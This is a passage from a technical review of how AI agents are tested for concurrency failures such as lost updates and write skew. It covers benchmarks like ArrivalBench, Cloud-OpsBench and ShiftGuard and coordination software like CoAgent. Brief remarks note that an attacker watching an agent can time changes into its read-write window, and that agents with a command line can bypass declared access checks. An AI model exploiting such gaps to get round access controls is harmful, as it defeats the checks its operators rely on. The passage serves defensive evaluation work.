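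With GPT-4o as the agent, the window between the first and second calls of a vulnerable pair in the Slack tasks averaged 1.70 seconds. If a relevant write happened every ten minutes, a window of that length would have a hit rate of about 0.3%, and the illustrative agent would fail 10.04% of the time instead of 10%. With windows this short, accidental changes would matter only on very busy records, but an attacker who can watch the agent can time a change to fall within the window.

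Lilienthal and Hong also tried to find and close the windows automatically. To find them, they gave GPT-4o the descriptions of every ordered pair of tools and asked whether the second tool could rely on a check made by the first. A monitor then halted the agent when a flagged pair appeared. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the supplied set and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The monitor worked only from tool descriptions, whereas the people who labelled the tasks also considered the user's request.

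Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky sequences did little, reducing the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66. Fusing a risky pair of tools into a single operation did much more for the pairs it covered, cutting the 1.70 seconds to 0.07. This reduces $W$ without relying on the language model. With all three defences together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Both percentages are low compared with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, presumably because they come from the automatic monitor, which misses most cases.

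### Code that works once

A similar problem arises in software engineering when an agent writes a program that has to keep running. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tests this with data pipelines, which are programs that process incoming records and update a table, such as one showing a shop's daily revenue. Kothari looked at nine existing benchmarks for data work and found that seven have the agent produce something that keeps state between runs. All seven grade it by running it once on fixed data.

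An ArrivalBench run goes as follows:

1. The agent receives a task and writes a database script. The instructions say that the script will run once for each new batch of records, but don't mention that batches may be faulty.
2. The harness runs the script on a fixed snapshot of the data. If the result is wrong, the agent sees the error and may try again, up to three attempts in all.
3. The agent stops. The harness runs its last script again on the same records, but delivers some of them late, out of order or twice, or interrupts the script and restarts it.
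4. The final table must match the one obtained by processing the complete set of records at once.

Kothari ran 40 tasks five times each with eleven models. Each model had between 86% and 100% of its scripts pass the snapshot test, and ten of the eleven models scored at least 97.9%. Of the scripts that passed, the share that later gave a wrong answer without raising an error ranged from 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.2% for Codestral. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both passed every snapshot test, but 16.7% of Opus's scripts and 48.2% of Sonnet's then failed silently.

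One script checked each new sale against the sales already stored, to avoid counting it twice. It didn't compare sales within the same batch, so when a batch contained the same sale twice, it stored both. The table showed revenue of 675 instead of 425.

The snapshot scores were near-perfect partly because the agent had three attempts and was correcting its work against the same test that graded it. First-attempt scores ranged from 64% to 100%, which separates the models somewhat, though in a different order from the later failures. Some of the silent failures were ordinary bugs. Codestral's scripts, for example, often went wrong even when several batches arrived complete and in order. Excluding Codestral, the silent failure rates ranged from 7.0% to 73.7%, or from 7.0% to 57.6% when counting only scripts that could handle such batches.

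A sceptic could say the models failed because nobody told them what to expect. When Kothari added a paragraph warning that data might arrive late, twice or out of order, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no silent failures, though with only 40 tasks that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 7.5%. Sonnet 5's silent failures fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its scripts crashed in 37% of runs instead of 9%, so its total failures fell only from 51% to 44%. Kothari replies that real work requests seldom include such warnings, because engineers are supposed to know that data can arrive this way. That seems fair, but a company could put the warning in its standing instructions.

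ArrivalBench tests an agent's code after the agent has stopped. An agent could write a faulty pipeline and still be careful with its own reads and writes, or the reverse, so the results support the case by analogy. They show that models with almost the same score on fixed data can differ greatly when the data keeps changing. They don't show how often data arrives with such faults in practice, because the faults were deliberately built into the delivery schedules. One person wrote all the tasks, and they all ran on one database program, DuckDB.

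### Whether multi-agent failures are concurrency failures

Yang and colleagues try to show that concurrency failures are already common. Their main evidence is a table that lists failure rates from two earlier studies and attributes each rate to a concurrency cause. These causes are their own interpretation, because they didn't rerun the experiments or check individual failures for a value that changed between a read and a write.

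One of the studies is *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and three people, including Yang, worked on both papers. Between 2 and 100 agents each hold a private share of the data and have to exchange information to compute an answer, such as the largest number overall. They work in rounds, and what an agent sends in one round is visible to the others in the next. The other study is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MAST taxonomy.

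| Rate in the table of Yang and colleagues | Cause they assign | What the original study recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Premature submission, 37.2% | Missing synchronization barriers | An agent answered before it had heard from enough others |
| Consensus failure, 29.9% | Concurrent conflicting states | The agents gave different final answers |
| Misalignment between agents, 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent state | Six kinds of failure in communication and reasoning |
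| Coordination overhead, up to 100% | A concurrency penalty that grows with scale | The share of a single agent's success rate that a team lost |

Silo-Bench is poorly suited to studying stale reads because each agent's starting data never changes. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after contacting 28 of 100 agents and got 208 instead of 114. Its information was incomplete but not out of date. A barrier, a rule that no agent may answer until all have reported, could have prevented this, and Liu and colleagues recommend explicit checkpoints. In that sense the failure is about synchronization, but the facts were fixed and the agent could have waited. Liu and colleagues consider reasoning the main weakness, because agents often had enough information and still combined it wrongly.

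Yang and colleagues also add the first two rates together and call the sum, 67.1%, a share of failures. But both rates are shares of all the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, including successful ones, and 67 runs count towards both. With each run counted once, the two categories cover 135 of about 301 runs, or 45%. They could cover as many as 91% of the failed runs, so the mistake doesn't exaggerate how common these two problems were, but the cause assigned to them lacks support.

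The coordination overhead has a similar weakness. It compares a team whose members each hold part of the data with a single agent that holds all of it. Teams of 50 agents running the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved none of the hardest tasks, while a single agent solved 26.7%. The difference reflects everything that goes wrong when agents split up a problem, including poor messages and arithmetic errors.

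The figure of about 37% for misalignment between agents appears to come from an earlier version of the MAST study. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, also reports about 37%, but the current version of the MAST study gives 32.3%, based on 1,642 recorded runs. The largest component of this misalignment, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. Other components include withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification.

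Cemri and colleagues illustrate withheld information with an agent that tries to log in to a phone app using an email address. A second agent has read that the username must be a phone number but doesn't mention it, and the login keeps failing. Nothing changed while the agents worked, so a stale read didn't cause this failure, though stale reads may be involved in some of the others recorded.

A second table lists studies in which changing how agents work together changed the result. Most of these changes affect more than concurrency. For example, removing the graph that orders tasks in the CodeR system cut the share of software issues it resolved from 22% to 10%, but the graph is also a plan, which helps even an agent working alone. The entry for another system, MegaAgent, reports that working in parallel cut the time from 4,505 seconds to 800, but this doesn't show how often agents fail.

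The most useful entry comes from Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, because they varied whether agents shared a workspace. In their system, a manager agent divides a programming job among several engineer agents. Each engineer works in its own copy of the code and tests its changes, and the manager then merges them into the main version. If a merge produces a conflict, the engineer who caused it has to resolve it. They compared this arrangement with a team in one shared workspace and with a single agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5:

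| Benchmark | Single agent | Team, shared workspace | Team, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Separate copies improved the team's score by 7.8 points on PaperBench and by 3.0 on Commit0-Lite, as one would expect if agents in a shared workspace damage each other's work. Some of the improvement may come from the merge step, which shows an engineer the conflicts and lets it fix them. On Commit0-Lite, the team in the shared workspace still did better than the single agent, so the benefit of extra agents outweighed any harm from sharing. Geng and Neubig's results are good evidence that shared state can lower a team's score, but they don't show what fraction of failures a second writer caused. They also come from teams of agents on one job, which probably collide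 more often than an agent and a clerk who only sometimes open the same account.

There is even less evidence from working companies. Khan's flight-booking example is constructed, and Khan treats finding production records of such failures as an open research question. Yang and colleagues leave validation on varied real workloads to future work. They ask for benchmarks that vary the competition for shared state and count conflicts, successful recoveries and wasted computation. Such a benchmark would let testers measure the hit rate and $r$, which they now have to guess.

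## The case for frozen and resettable environments

Many benchmark builders think that responding to the gap by replacing frozen tests with evaluations on live systems would lose more than it gains. To compare two agents fairly, a tester has to give both the same conditions. The expected answers also have to stay true, and each run has to be cheap enough to repeat. Live systems make all of these requirements harder to meet.

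### The same conditions for every agent

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version of the argument about conditions. The benchmark tests root-cause analysis in cloud software. An agent receives a report of a symptom, such as failing payments, and has to identify the faulty component and what is wrong with it. Several older benchmarks run this test on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs many small services. The tester injects a fault, and the agent investigates while the cluster keeps running.

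Wang and colleagues object that the same fault, injected with the same settings, can differ in severity, duration and reach from one run to the next. These depend on the traffic and spare capacity at the time, where the cluster has placed each service, and how many failed requests the services are retrying. If one agent finds the fault and another doesn't, the second may have had a harder version of it.

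They argue this from the way clusters work and don't measure how large the variation is. They also accept that repeated live runs can estimate an agent's average score and its spread. A tester could alternate two agents on the same cluster, so that neither gets more than its share of busy afternoons. Comparison on a live system is therefore possible, but it takes more runs. Suppose an agent's score varies from run to run with variance $\sigma_m^2$ because of the model's own randomness, and with a further variance $\sigma_e^2$ because of the environment. If the tester runs each of two agents $n$ times, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

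$$\frac{2(\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_e^2)}{n}$$

Freezing the environment removes $\sigma_e^2$ but leaves $\sigma_m^2$, which is not small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output least random.

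If each agent's score in a frozen environment has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a tester needs five runs of each agent before a true 2-point advantage is at least twice the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores. If a live environment doubled the variance, the tester would need nine runs of each.

### Investigating a snapshot

It may seem that an agent can't investigate a system that has been switched off. Cloud-OpsBench gets round this by recording the answers to the questions an agent might ask:

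1. Software injects a fault into a working cluster with simulated users. The cluster runs either an online shop with 11 services or a train-ticket system with 41.
2. A verifier checks that the fault is active and that the expected symptoms have appeared. Of 800 planned faults, 754 passed.
3. The software runs twelve diagnostic tools on the services, machines and files in the cluster and saves the responses, on average 599 per case for the shop and 1,708 for the ticket system.
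4. The tested agent receives the symptom and the same twelve tools. It chooses what to look at, and each tool returns the saved response. A query that the recording doesn't cover returns an error or an empty result.

In a frozen environment, two agents that make the same query get the same response, even if they follow different lines of inquiry. Because the set of responses is finite, annotators could also list the responses that establish each fact needed for the diagnosis. The benchmark can then check whether an agent gathered enough evidence as well as whether its answer was right.

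Across eleven models, agents correctly named both the component and the type of fault in an average of 59% of the shop cases and 49% of the ticket cases. GLM-5.1 had the best score on the shop, at 78%, and GPT-5 had the best on the ticket system, at 68%. GPT-5 reached the right answer without complete evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket cases. In one shop case, a service was looking for a backend labeled "shipping_service", but the backend's actual label was "shippingservice". The agent correctly reported a mismatch but never looked up the actual label.

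Frozen conditions are particularly useful for comparing harnesses. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in several harnesses. Reflection and OpenCode each diagnosed 84% of the shop cases correctly, but Reflection gathered complete evidence in 68% of cases and OpenCode in 81%. On a live cluster, some of that difference could have come from differences in the faults each harness faced.

The method works because the agents only read from the system. Once an agent restarts a service, the saved responses no longer describe the system. Testing repairs requires a sandbox that carries out the agent's writes and resets afterwards, as τ-bench does. Wang and colleagues leave systems whose state changes to future work, and ask that any extension to them keep the conditions matched. A snapshot also preserves only one version of each fault, so an agent that happens to suit that version will have the same advantage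 in every run. Using hundreds of different cases, rather than repeating the same one, reduces this problem.

### Answers that stay true

A grader needs the right answer, and on a live website that answer can change. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) measured this for Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded web tasks. About a year after its release, they tried a sample of 780 tasks on the actual websites and found that 96 (12%) had expired. They had already excluded tasks that mentioned specific dates or times. They built a new live benchmark from 542 of the remaining tasks and had to repair 18 of those within three months. At that rate, about 13% would need repair in a year.

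These figures are from 2024 and describe one set of consumer websites. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure, with nearly half of Mind2Web's original tasks out of date within two years. The exclusion of time-sensitive tasks may explain part of the difference.

Expired tasks can hide progress. Suppose an agent solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks this year. By next year, 12% of the tasks have expired and count as failures. A better agent that solves 55% of the remaining tasks scores only 48.4% overall, so it looks slightly worse than its predecessor.

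Some tasks are almost impossible to grade on a live site. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tedious jobs such as finding the highest-rated product in a category or adding up the comments on 40 forum posts. On a real site, one new review or comment can change the answer, so *WebChoreArena* uses the simulated websites of an older benchmark, WebArena.

Simulated sites have faults too. Miyai and colleagues found annotation or grading errors in about 20% of the WebArena tasks they considered, and in 2025 WebArena's map site stopped returning search results for places. Epoch AI, a research organization, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems in one evaluation because of infrastructure trouble. But once a tester corrects a wrong answer in a frozen test, the correction lasts.

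### Studying change without the live web

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests whether agents can cope when websites change. Ishmam and Marino built their own sites for this because real ones change slowly, unpredictably and outside the researcher's control. They made an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of web design. The 231 tasks and the underlying data are the same in every version, so a difference in scores between versions comes from the site's design.

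The tests used fairly small open models. Qwen-3 VL 8B, working from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links, completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version of the site. When it read the page's HTML instead, the range narrowed to between 20.4% and 27.8%. A related model, Qwen-3 4B, trained only on the oldest version, scored 23.0% on that version and 9.7% on a modern one. On the live web, a researcher would have had to wait years for such a redesign, and the site's content would have changed as well.

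The sites don't switch versions during a task and nobody else edits the data, so Ishmam and Marino measure how well agents handle an unfamiliar design. That is a different skill from noticing that a record has changed since the agent read it. Still, their method shows that a test can include change and remain repeatable.

### The cost of repeating a run

For every live run on a cluster, the tester has to restore a clean state, warm up the traffic, inject the fault, check that it has taken effect, and clean up afterwards. Testing eleven models once on each of 754 cases takes 8,294 runs. If preparation and clean-up took ten minutes per run, they alone would occupy a cluster for about 58 days. With snapshots, the tester prepares each fault once and then loads a file of a few megabytes for each run.

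Freezing an environment saves money by reducing the number of passes a tester needs through the tasks, not by making the model cheaper. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which evaluates many agents on existing benchmarks, gives costs for Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. For ten of the agents it lists, one pass cost between $171 and $1,610. Most of that presumably paid for model calls, which a simulated site would also require. If the most expensive agent needed five passes instead of nine, the tester would save about $6,400.

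### Simulated and real websites compared

If frozen tests are so much easier to run, it matters how closely their scores match scores on real sites. Miyai and colleagues made a small comparison. In addition to their 532 tasks on simulated sites, they wrote 70 tasks of the same tedious kind for real websites and ran three models on both:

| Model | Simulated sites | Real sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
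| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 |

The two stronger models did much worse on real sites, which is consistent with frozen tests understating failure, but the comparison can't show that changes by other people caused the drop. The 70 tasks on real sites were different and may have been harder. Many of the real sites also blocked the agents for security reasons, which would lower the score even if nothing on the site changed. The content changed often enough that Miyai and colleagues found it hard to verify the results, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong. Finally, the agents had written tips on how to use the simulated sites, which may have raised their scores there.

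Nobody here ran the same tasks on the same copy of a site both with and without other people making changes, which a tester would need to do to isolate the effect of those changes.

Miyai and colleagues point out that the three models finished in the same order on simulated and real sites, and take this as support for simulated tests. The support is weak because GPT-4o was so far behind that it would have finished last on almost any test, and GPT-5 completed only 22 tasks on the real sites to Gemini's 17. Most of the tasks also involved collecting information, so the comparison provides little evidence about agents that change shared records.

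Another often-cited gap has even less to do with frozen tests, because both benchmarks involved use live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web and found that agents scored far lower on it than they reportedly had on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. Yuan and colleagues give the example of Browser Use, an agent with a reported score of about 90% on WebVoyager and 30% on Online-Mind2Web. To explain the drop, they point to Online-Mind2Web's wider range of tasks and stricter human grading.

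### What "live" combines

When people call a test live, they may mean that its content goes out of date between runs, that its infrastructure is noisy, or that others write to the system during a run. These conditions affect an agent differently, and a tester can deal with each separately.

Content can become outdated between runs. In the shop, a product that was on sale when the tester wrote the task may be gone by the time the next agent tries it. The expected answer is then out of date, even though the agent reads the current catalogue and nothing changes while it works. The tester can freeze the catalogue or, to study redesigns, build several fixed versions, as Ishmam and Marino did.

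Infrastructure noise comes from the machines that run the test. It produced the 6-point gap that Anthropic found on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where no other people or programs were changing the system. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of that work, reports that Anthropic compared six levels of computing resources. Up to about three times the specified amount, extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, they helped agents solve problems they otherwise couldn't. A tester can control this by fixing the resources and reporting them. Much of the variation that Wang and colleagues describe in live clusters is also infrastructure noise, because load and scheduling can change how a fault looks without anyone editing the records that the agent uses.

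Of these, only writes during the run, such as the clerk's credit of 50, can cause a lost update or write skew. Fixing the computing resources or updating the expected answers every month won't show how an agent handles such writes.

### Adding only the missing writer

This distinction gives defenders of frozen tests a good reply to their critics. If the missing failures come from writes during the run, a tester can add those writes and leave everything else frozen. In the shop example, a script could add 50 to the account as soon as the agent has read the balance of 100. The correct final balance would be 170. Every agent would face the same change, the tester could reset the account afterwards, and no real customer would lose money if the agent failed.

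The reply includes the concession that a test without other writers can't detect these failures. It keeps only one part of the original position, the need for known starting conditions, a known correct answer and a reset. A test can meet those requirements and still include a second writer, as long as the tester controls what that writer does.

A script can include only the collisions its designer thought of. It also can't show how often collisions happen in a particular company, because the designer decides when the clerk acts.

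## The case for testing the write path instead of the model

A script that adds 50 to the customer's account while the agent works tests both whether the agent notices the change and whether the shop's software would let the agent overwrite the clerk's credit. On a third view, only the software is worth testing. The software that applies the write should prevent races, because it is the only component that has the current balance at the moment of writing.

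Even a careful agent can't prevent lost updates on its own. If it rereads the account just before writing, the window shrinks from 40 seconds to perhaps eight, the time the model needs for one more step, but the clerk can still write in between. The database can eliminate the window by comparing the version number and changing the balance in a single indivisible step, and then even a careless model can't cause a lost update on that account.

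Testing a commit guard also costs little, because a script can simulate both the agent and the clerk and repeat the collision thousands of times without calling a language model. If the company switches to a new model, it would have to rerun an agent test, but the result of the guard test still holds.

### Locks, restarts and slow agents

Database theory defines precisely what the write path has to prevent. In Lyu and colleagues' summary, the order of two tasks matters if one reads what the other wrote, if both write the same item, or if one overwrites something the other has read. Each of these dependencies can be drawn as an arrow from the earlier task to the later one, and the run is serializable if the arrows never form a loop.

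The shop's lost update does form a loop. The agent read the balance before the clerk changed it, so the agent's task has to come first. But the agent then overwrote the clerk's 150, so the clerk's task has to come first too, and no order satisfies both requirements.

Two standard methods rule out loops. In two-phase locking, a task takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and holds them all until it finishes. In optimistic concurrency control, a task keeps its writes in a private buffer, and at the end the software checks whether anything the task read has since changed. If so, the software discards the buffer and restarts the task. PostgreSQL takes an optimistic approach at its SERIALIZABLE level and aborts transactions whose reads and writes might form a loop.

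Both methods suit transactions that last milliseconds. Yang and colleagues point out that with a slow agent, locks keep others waiting and restarts waste minutes of reasoning. The agent's wide reading makes both problems worse. An agent that lists every service in a cluster would lock all of them or, under the optimistic method, have to start again if anyone changed one.

Some actions don't fit either method. An agent debugging a cluster has to restart a service and see what happens, so its write can't wait in a buffer. If a deadlock later forces the software to cancel the task, the database has no general way to undo the restart.

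### The canary and CoAgent

Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure of this kind on a live cluster. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong software image. One agent had to find and repair every affected service. A second agent was preparing a canary for one of the three, geo. A canary is a trial copy of a service that will later receive a small share of real traffic.

1. The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the wrong image.
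2. The canary agent reads geo's image, which is still the wrong one.
3. The canary agent creates a canary with that image.
4. The repair agent fixes the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, and the canary kept the bad image. If the repair agent had run first, the canary agent would have copied the correct image. If the canary agent had run first, the repair agent would have found four faulty services. This is write skew, which a version check on the object being written would have missed.

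Lyu and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they claim that no stronger model would have acted differently. The repair agent's closing check listed the new canary, but the agent dismissed it as outside the incident. A more suspicious model might have looked at the canary's image. Still, a reviewer reading either agent's transcript would probably not mark any mistakes.

They built CoAgent, software that sits between the agents and their tools, to make such runs serializable without long locks or full restarts. It gives each agent a rank at launch and aims for the result that the agents would have produced one after another in that order. Each tool declares what it reads and writes. The rest works as follows:

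1. When an agent reads something, CoAgent returns the value that includes writes by lower-ranked agents and leaves out writes by higher-ranked ones.
2. Most writes take effect immediately.
3. If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent puts a notice in the second agent's context. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it.
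4. If two writes land in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them, using an undo command that each tool prepared in advance. The model plays no part in this.
5. An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, waits until all lower-ranked agents have finished.

The fixed order prevents an endless exchange of notices. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both start at 8, and one agent has to set $x$ to half of $y$ while another sets $y$ to half of $x$. If each agent received a notice of the other's write, they would keep halving their numbers forever. Under the fixed order, the first agent sets $x$ to 4 and ignores the second agent's write. The second agent sets $y$ to 4, learns that $x$ has changed, corrects $y$ to 2 and finishes.

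In the canary case the repair agent ranked first. When it fixed geo, the canary agent received a notice and corrected the canary's image with one command. Lyu and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in five ways:

| Method | Time | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| Both at once, no control | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct |
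| Optimistic, with restart | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

With locks, each agent soon held something the other needed, and the software had to cancel and restart the canary agent. The optimistic method let both agents finish and then discarded about 32 seconds of the canary agent's work.

The full experiment ran ten pairs of tasks ten times each. Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from WorkBench and five from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft test of cloud repairs, and wrote a conflicting partner for each. The agents ran on DeepSeek v4 flash. Without any concurrency control, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent's share of correct trials was within about five points of the share when agents took turns, and it was 1.4 times as fast while using 1.15 times the tokens. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. The optimistic method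 was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times the tokens. Every pair was built to conflict, which is close to the worst case for locks and restarts. They would waste much less time and far fewer tokens on a system where agents seldom conflict.

CoAgent only partly supports the view that testers can leave the model out. Its proof of serializability assumes that an agent judges each notice correctly, but in five of the 100 trials the agent misjudged one. A tester therefore has to measure the model's judgement as part of the write path.

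The proof also assumes that every action goes through a tool with declared reads and writes. An agent with an unrestricted command line can bypass these tools, as Li, Huang and colleagues showed for the access checks in three coding agents. CoAgent replaces the command line with a growing set of tools, which a second agent builds on request. On 71 AIOpsLab tasks, agents restricted to these tools solved 63, and agents with a command line solved 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tool list, which contains hints about where faults tend to be, so the result is not evidence about concurrency. It does suggest that removing the command line needn't make agents less capable.

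### Guards that block too much

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how often commit guards stop harmful writes and how often they interfere with harmless ones. Both rates matter because a guard that refused every write would be safe but useless. The paper's test system, ShiftGuard, runs sixteen infrastructure operations on PostgreSQL, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone a role.

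Each operation has a contract, a list of conditions under which it is safe. An agent may promote a data snapshot, for example, if the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows it and the data is intact. ShiftGuard pairs changes that break the contract with changes that don't. Suppose the agent has read the snapshot at version 17:

| Change before the agent writes | Effect on the action | Global-epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
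|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Invalidating | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes, version becomes 18 | Benign | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere, version stays 17 | Benign | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The global-epoch guard keeps one counter for the whole system and blocks the write if anything has changed. The version guard checks only the record's own counter. The predicate guard puts the contract into the database command itself instead of using a counter, for example "mark this snapshot as promoted where validation has passed and policy allows it". If the record no longer meets the conditions, the command changes nothing.

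Zheng and colleagues first used barrier injection, which forces the other writer's change into the gap every time. A script acted as the agent and always proposed the right action for the state it had read. They ran 3,520 trials of each method, of which 1,600 had an invalidating change, 1,600 had a benign one and 320 had none.

| Method | Unsafe writes after invalidating changes | Benign changes blocked |
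|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 100% | 0% |
| Check, then write separately | 100% | 0% |
| Global-epoch guard | 0% | 100% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% |

The percentages depend on the mix of changes that the researchers chose. The version guard blocked all 1,280 benign changes that touched the record and none of the 320 that happened elsewhere, which gives 80%. With an even split, it would have blocked 50%. Checking and then writing was unsafe in 45.5% of all trials because that share of trials contained an invalidating change. Neither figure is a forecast for a company's own system, but the company can use the finding about which changes each guard blocks and count how often those changes occur in its own logs.

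The final state was correct in 74.4% of trials with the predicate guard, 38.1% with the version guard and 29.0% with the global-epoch guard. The correct trials include about 700 per guard in which the guard blocked the agent and the other writer had already produced a valid result, so these rates describe the state of the system better than the agent's own success.

PostgreSQL's SERIALIZABLE transactions did as well as the predicate guard on safety and completed work, but they had to retry in every trial where the record changed. Their median delay was 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the predicate guard. Either delay is negligible after eight seconds of model inference. However, each transaction began only after the agent had chosen its action, so the test leaves out the overhead of keeping a transaction open during inference, which made locks and restarts so unattractive in the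 CoAgent experiment.

### Proposals from real models

Zheng and colleagues then replaced the script with 3,456 proposals from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. Given a record, each model proposed an action and stated the version number it expected and its confidence. The researchers saved the proposals and ran every one through every guard, so any difference between two guards' results came from the guards and not from variation in the models' output. The guards ranked in the same order as they had with the script.

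Without a guard, 41.7% of the writes by Qwen and Gemma were unsafe. A much larger model, Gemma4-31B, had exactly the same rate. The models' confidence predicted which writes would be unsafe about as well as chance. The write-path view predicts both results, because a model's output can't reflect a change made after the model last read the system.

But the experiment's design favours this view. Each model made one proposal and could not reread the record, so a careful model couldn't distinguish itself from a careless one. In Li's experiment with lost replies, frontier models mostly avoided duplicates by checking first, which shows that the difference between careful and careless models can be large when they are able to check.

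One result did depend on the model. A version guard compares a record's current version with the version the agent read. No unsafe writes got through when the software recorded that second version itself, but 4.9% of proposals led to unsafe writes when the guard used the version number in the agent's proposal.

Phi-4-mini gave a version other than the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. If the model reads version 17 but writes 18, and another writer's change then moves the record to 18, the numbers match and the guard lets the write through. The unsafe rate was 14.7% for Phi-4-mini and zero for the other two models. In a separate test, Llama-3.2-3B reached 14.8% in one batch of proposals and 31.7% in another. Two models of around 30 billion parameters stayed at or below 1.1%, so frontier models would probably make this mistake less often. But the remedy is so simple that there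 is hardly a reason to rely on the model, since the harness already has access to every read and can store the version itself.

### Forced and accidental collisions

In the barrier trials, checking a record and then writing to it in a separate step looked as bad as not checking at all. Timed injection, in which other writers act at a set rate and hit the window only sometimes, gave a very different result. Zheng and colleagues ran four scripted agents that read a record, waited 0.05 or 0.3 seconds in place of thinking, and then wrote. Meanwhile, 1, 4 or 16 other writers each made about 20 changes a second.

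With sixteen writers, the longer wait, and mostly invalidating changes, writing without a check was unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. Checking first was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts in any configuration, or one write in 400. The check came after the wait, so another change had only a fraction of a millisecond to land between the check and the write. The barrier trials had put a change into that gap every time.

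The forced collisions prove that the flaw exists, and the timed ones indicate roughly how often it would do harm under a particular load. That load was less extreme than it sounds, because other writers hit about three quarters of the windows, and the hit-rate formula gives the same rate for an agent with a window of about 15 minutes on a record that changes every ten minutes.

A low rate of harm also depends on what does the checking. Here a program checked the record and wrote to it almost immediately. If a language model rereads the record through a tool and then takes eight seconds to produce the write, the gap between the check and the write is thousands of times as long.

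In the timed runs, false alarms also prevented many correct outcomes when most changes were harmless. With sixteen writers, the longer wait and 70% of changes harmless, the final state was correct in 77.8% of attempts with the predicate guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the global-epoch guard. Even with one other writer and the short wait, the global-epoch guard blocked more than 90% of attempts, mainly because the test's own set-up writes kept advancing its counter.

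### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The predicate guard appears to perform best, but it can fail when a condition is missing. Zheng and colleagues tested this by removing conditions. Without the policy condition, the guard allowed every write that a policy change should have stopped. Without the check on the record's status, it missed 81% of the stale reads. Removing only the data-integrity condition changed nothing, because the check for an effect that had already happened caught the same cases. When they removed both, a quarter of the half-finished operations got through. A tester who removes one condition at a time could easily conclude that the integrity check is unnecessary.

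They also added five hazards that the contracts didn't mention:

- Another job starts using a file just before the agent deletes it.
- An approval expires before the agent grants the role.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot before the agent promotes an older one.
- Someone else starts replacing a credential that the agent is about to replace.
- The quota runs out before the agent adds workers to a job.

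The predicate guard let through all five hazards in every trial. The researchers had picked hazards outside its contract, so this result was certain and doesn't show how often real contracts omit a condition. The comparison with the cruder guards is more informative. The version guard blocked the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the credential, because those changes touched the record and moved its version number. It didn't rely on a list of conditions that might be incomplete. The predicate guard therefore saves more work if whoever writes its contract knows all the conditions, but otherwise the version guard is safer. No guard caught the file or the quota, since the relevant facts were in other tables.

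The program that decided whether each write was safe could miss the same conditions as the guards. It used a separate list of requirements, but the same team wrote both the list and the guards for the same sixteen operations. If the team overlooked a condition in both, the test would count the resulting damage as a success.

Repairing the file hazard turned out to be harder than adding the missing condition. Zheng and colleagues first extended the deletion command with a check that no job refers to the file. This worked when the reference was already in the database. When the two operations overlapped, the file disappeared anyway:

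1. Another job locks the file's record and adds a reference to the file.
2. The deletion command starts, finds the record locked and waits.
3. The other job finishes and releases the lock.
4. The deletion resumes, but its check uses a view of the reference table from before step 3. It finds no reference and deletes the file.

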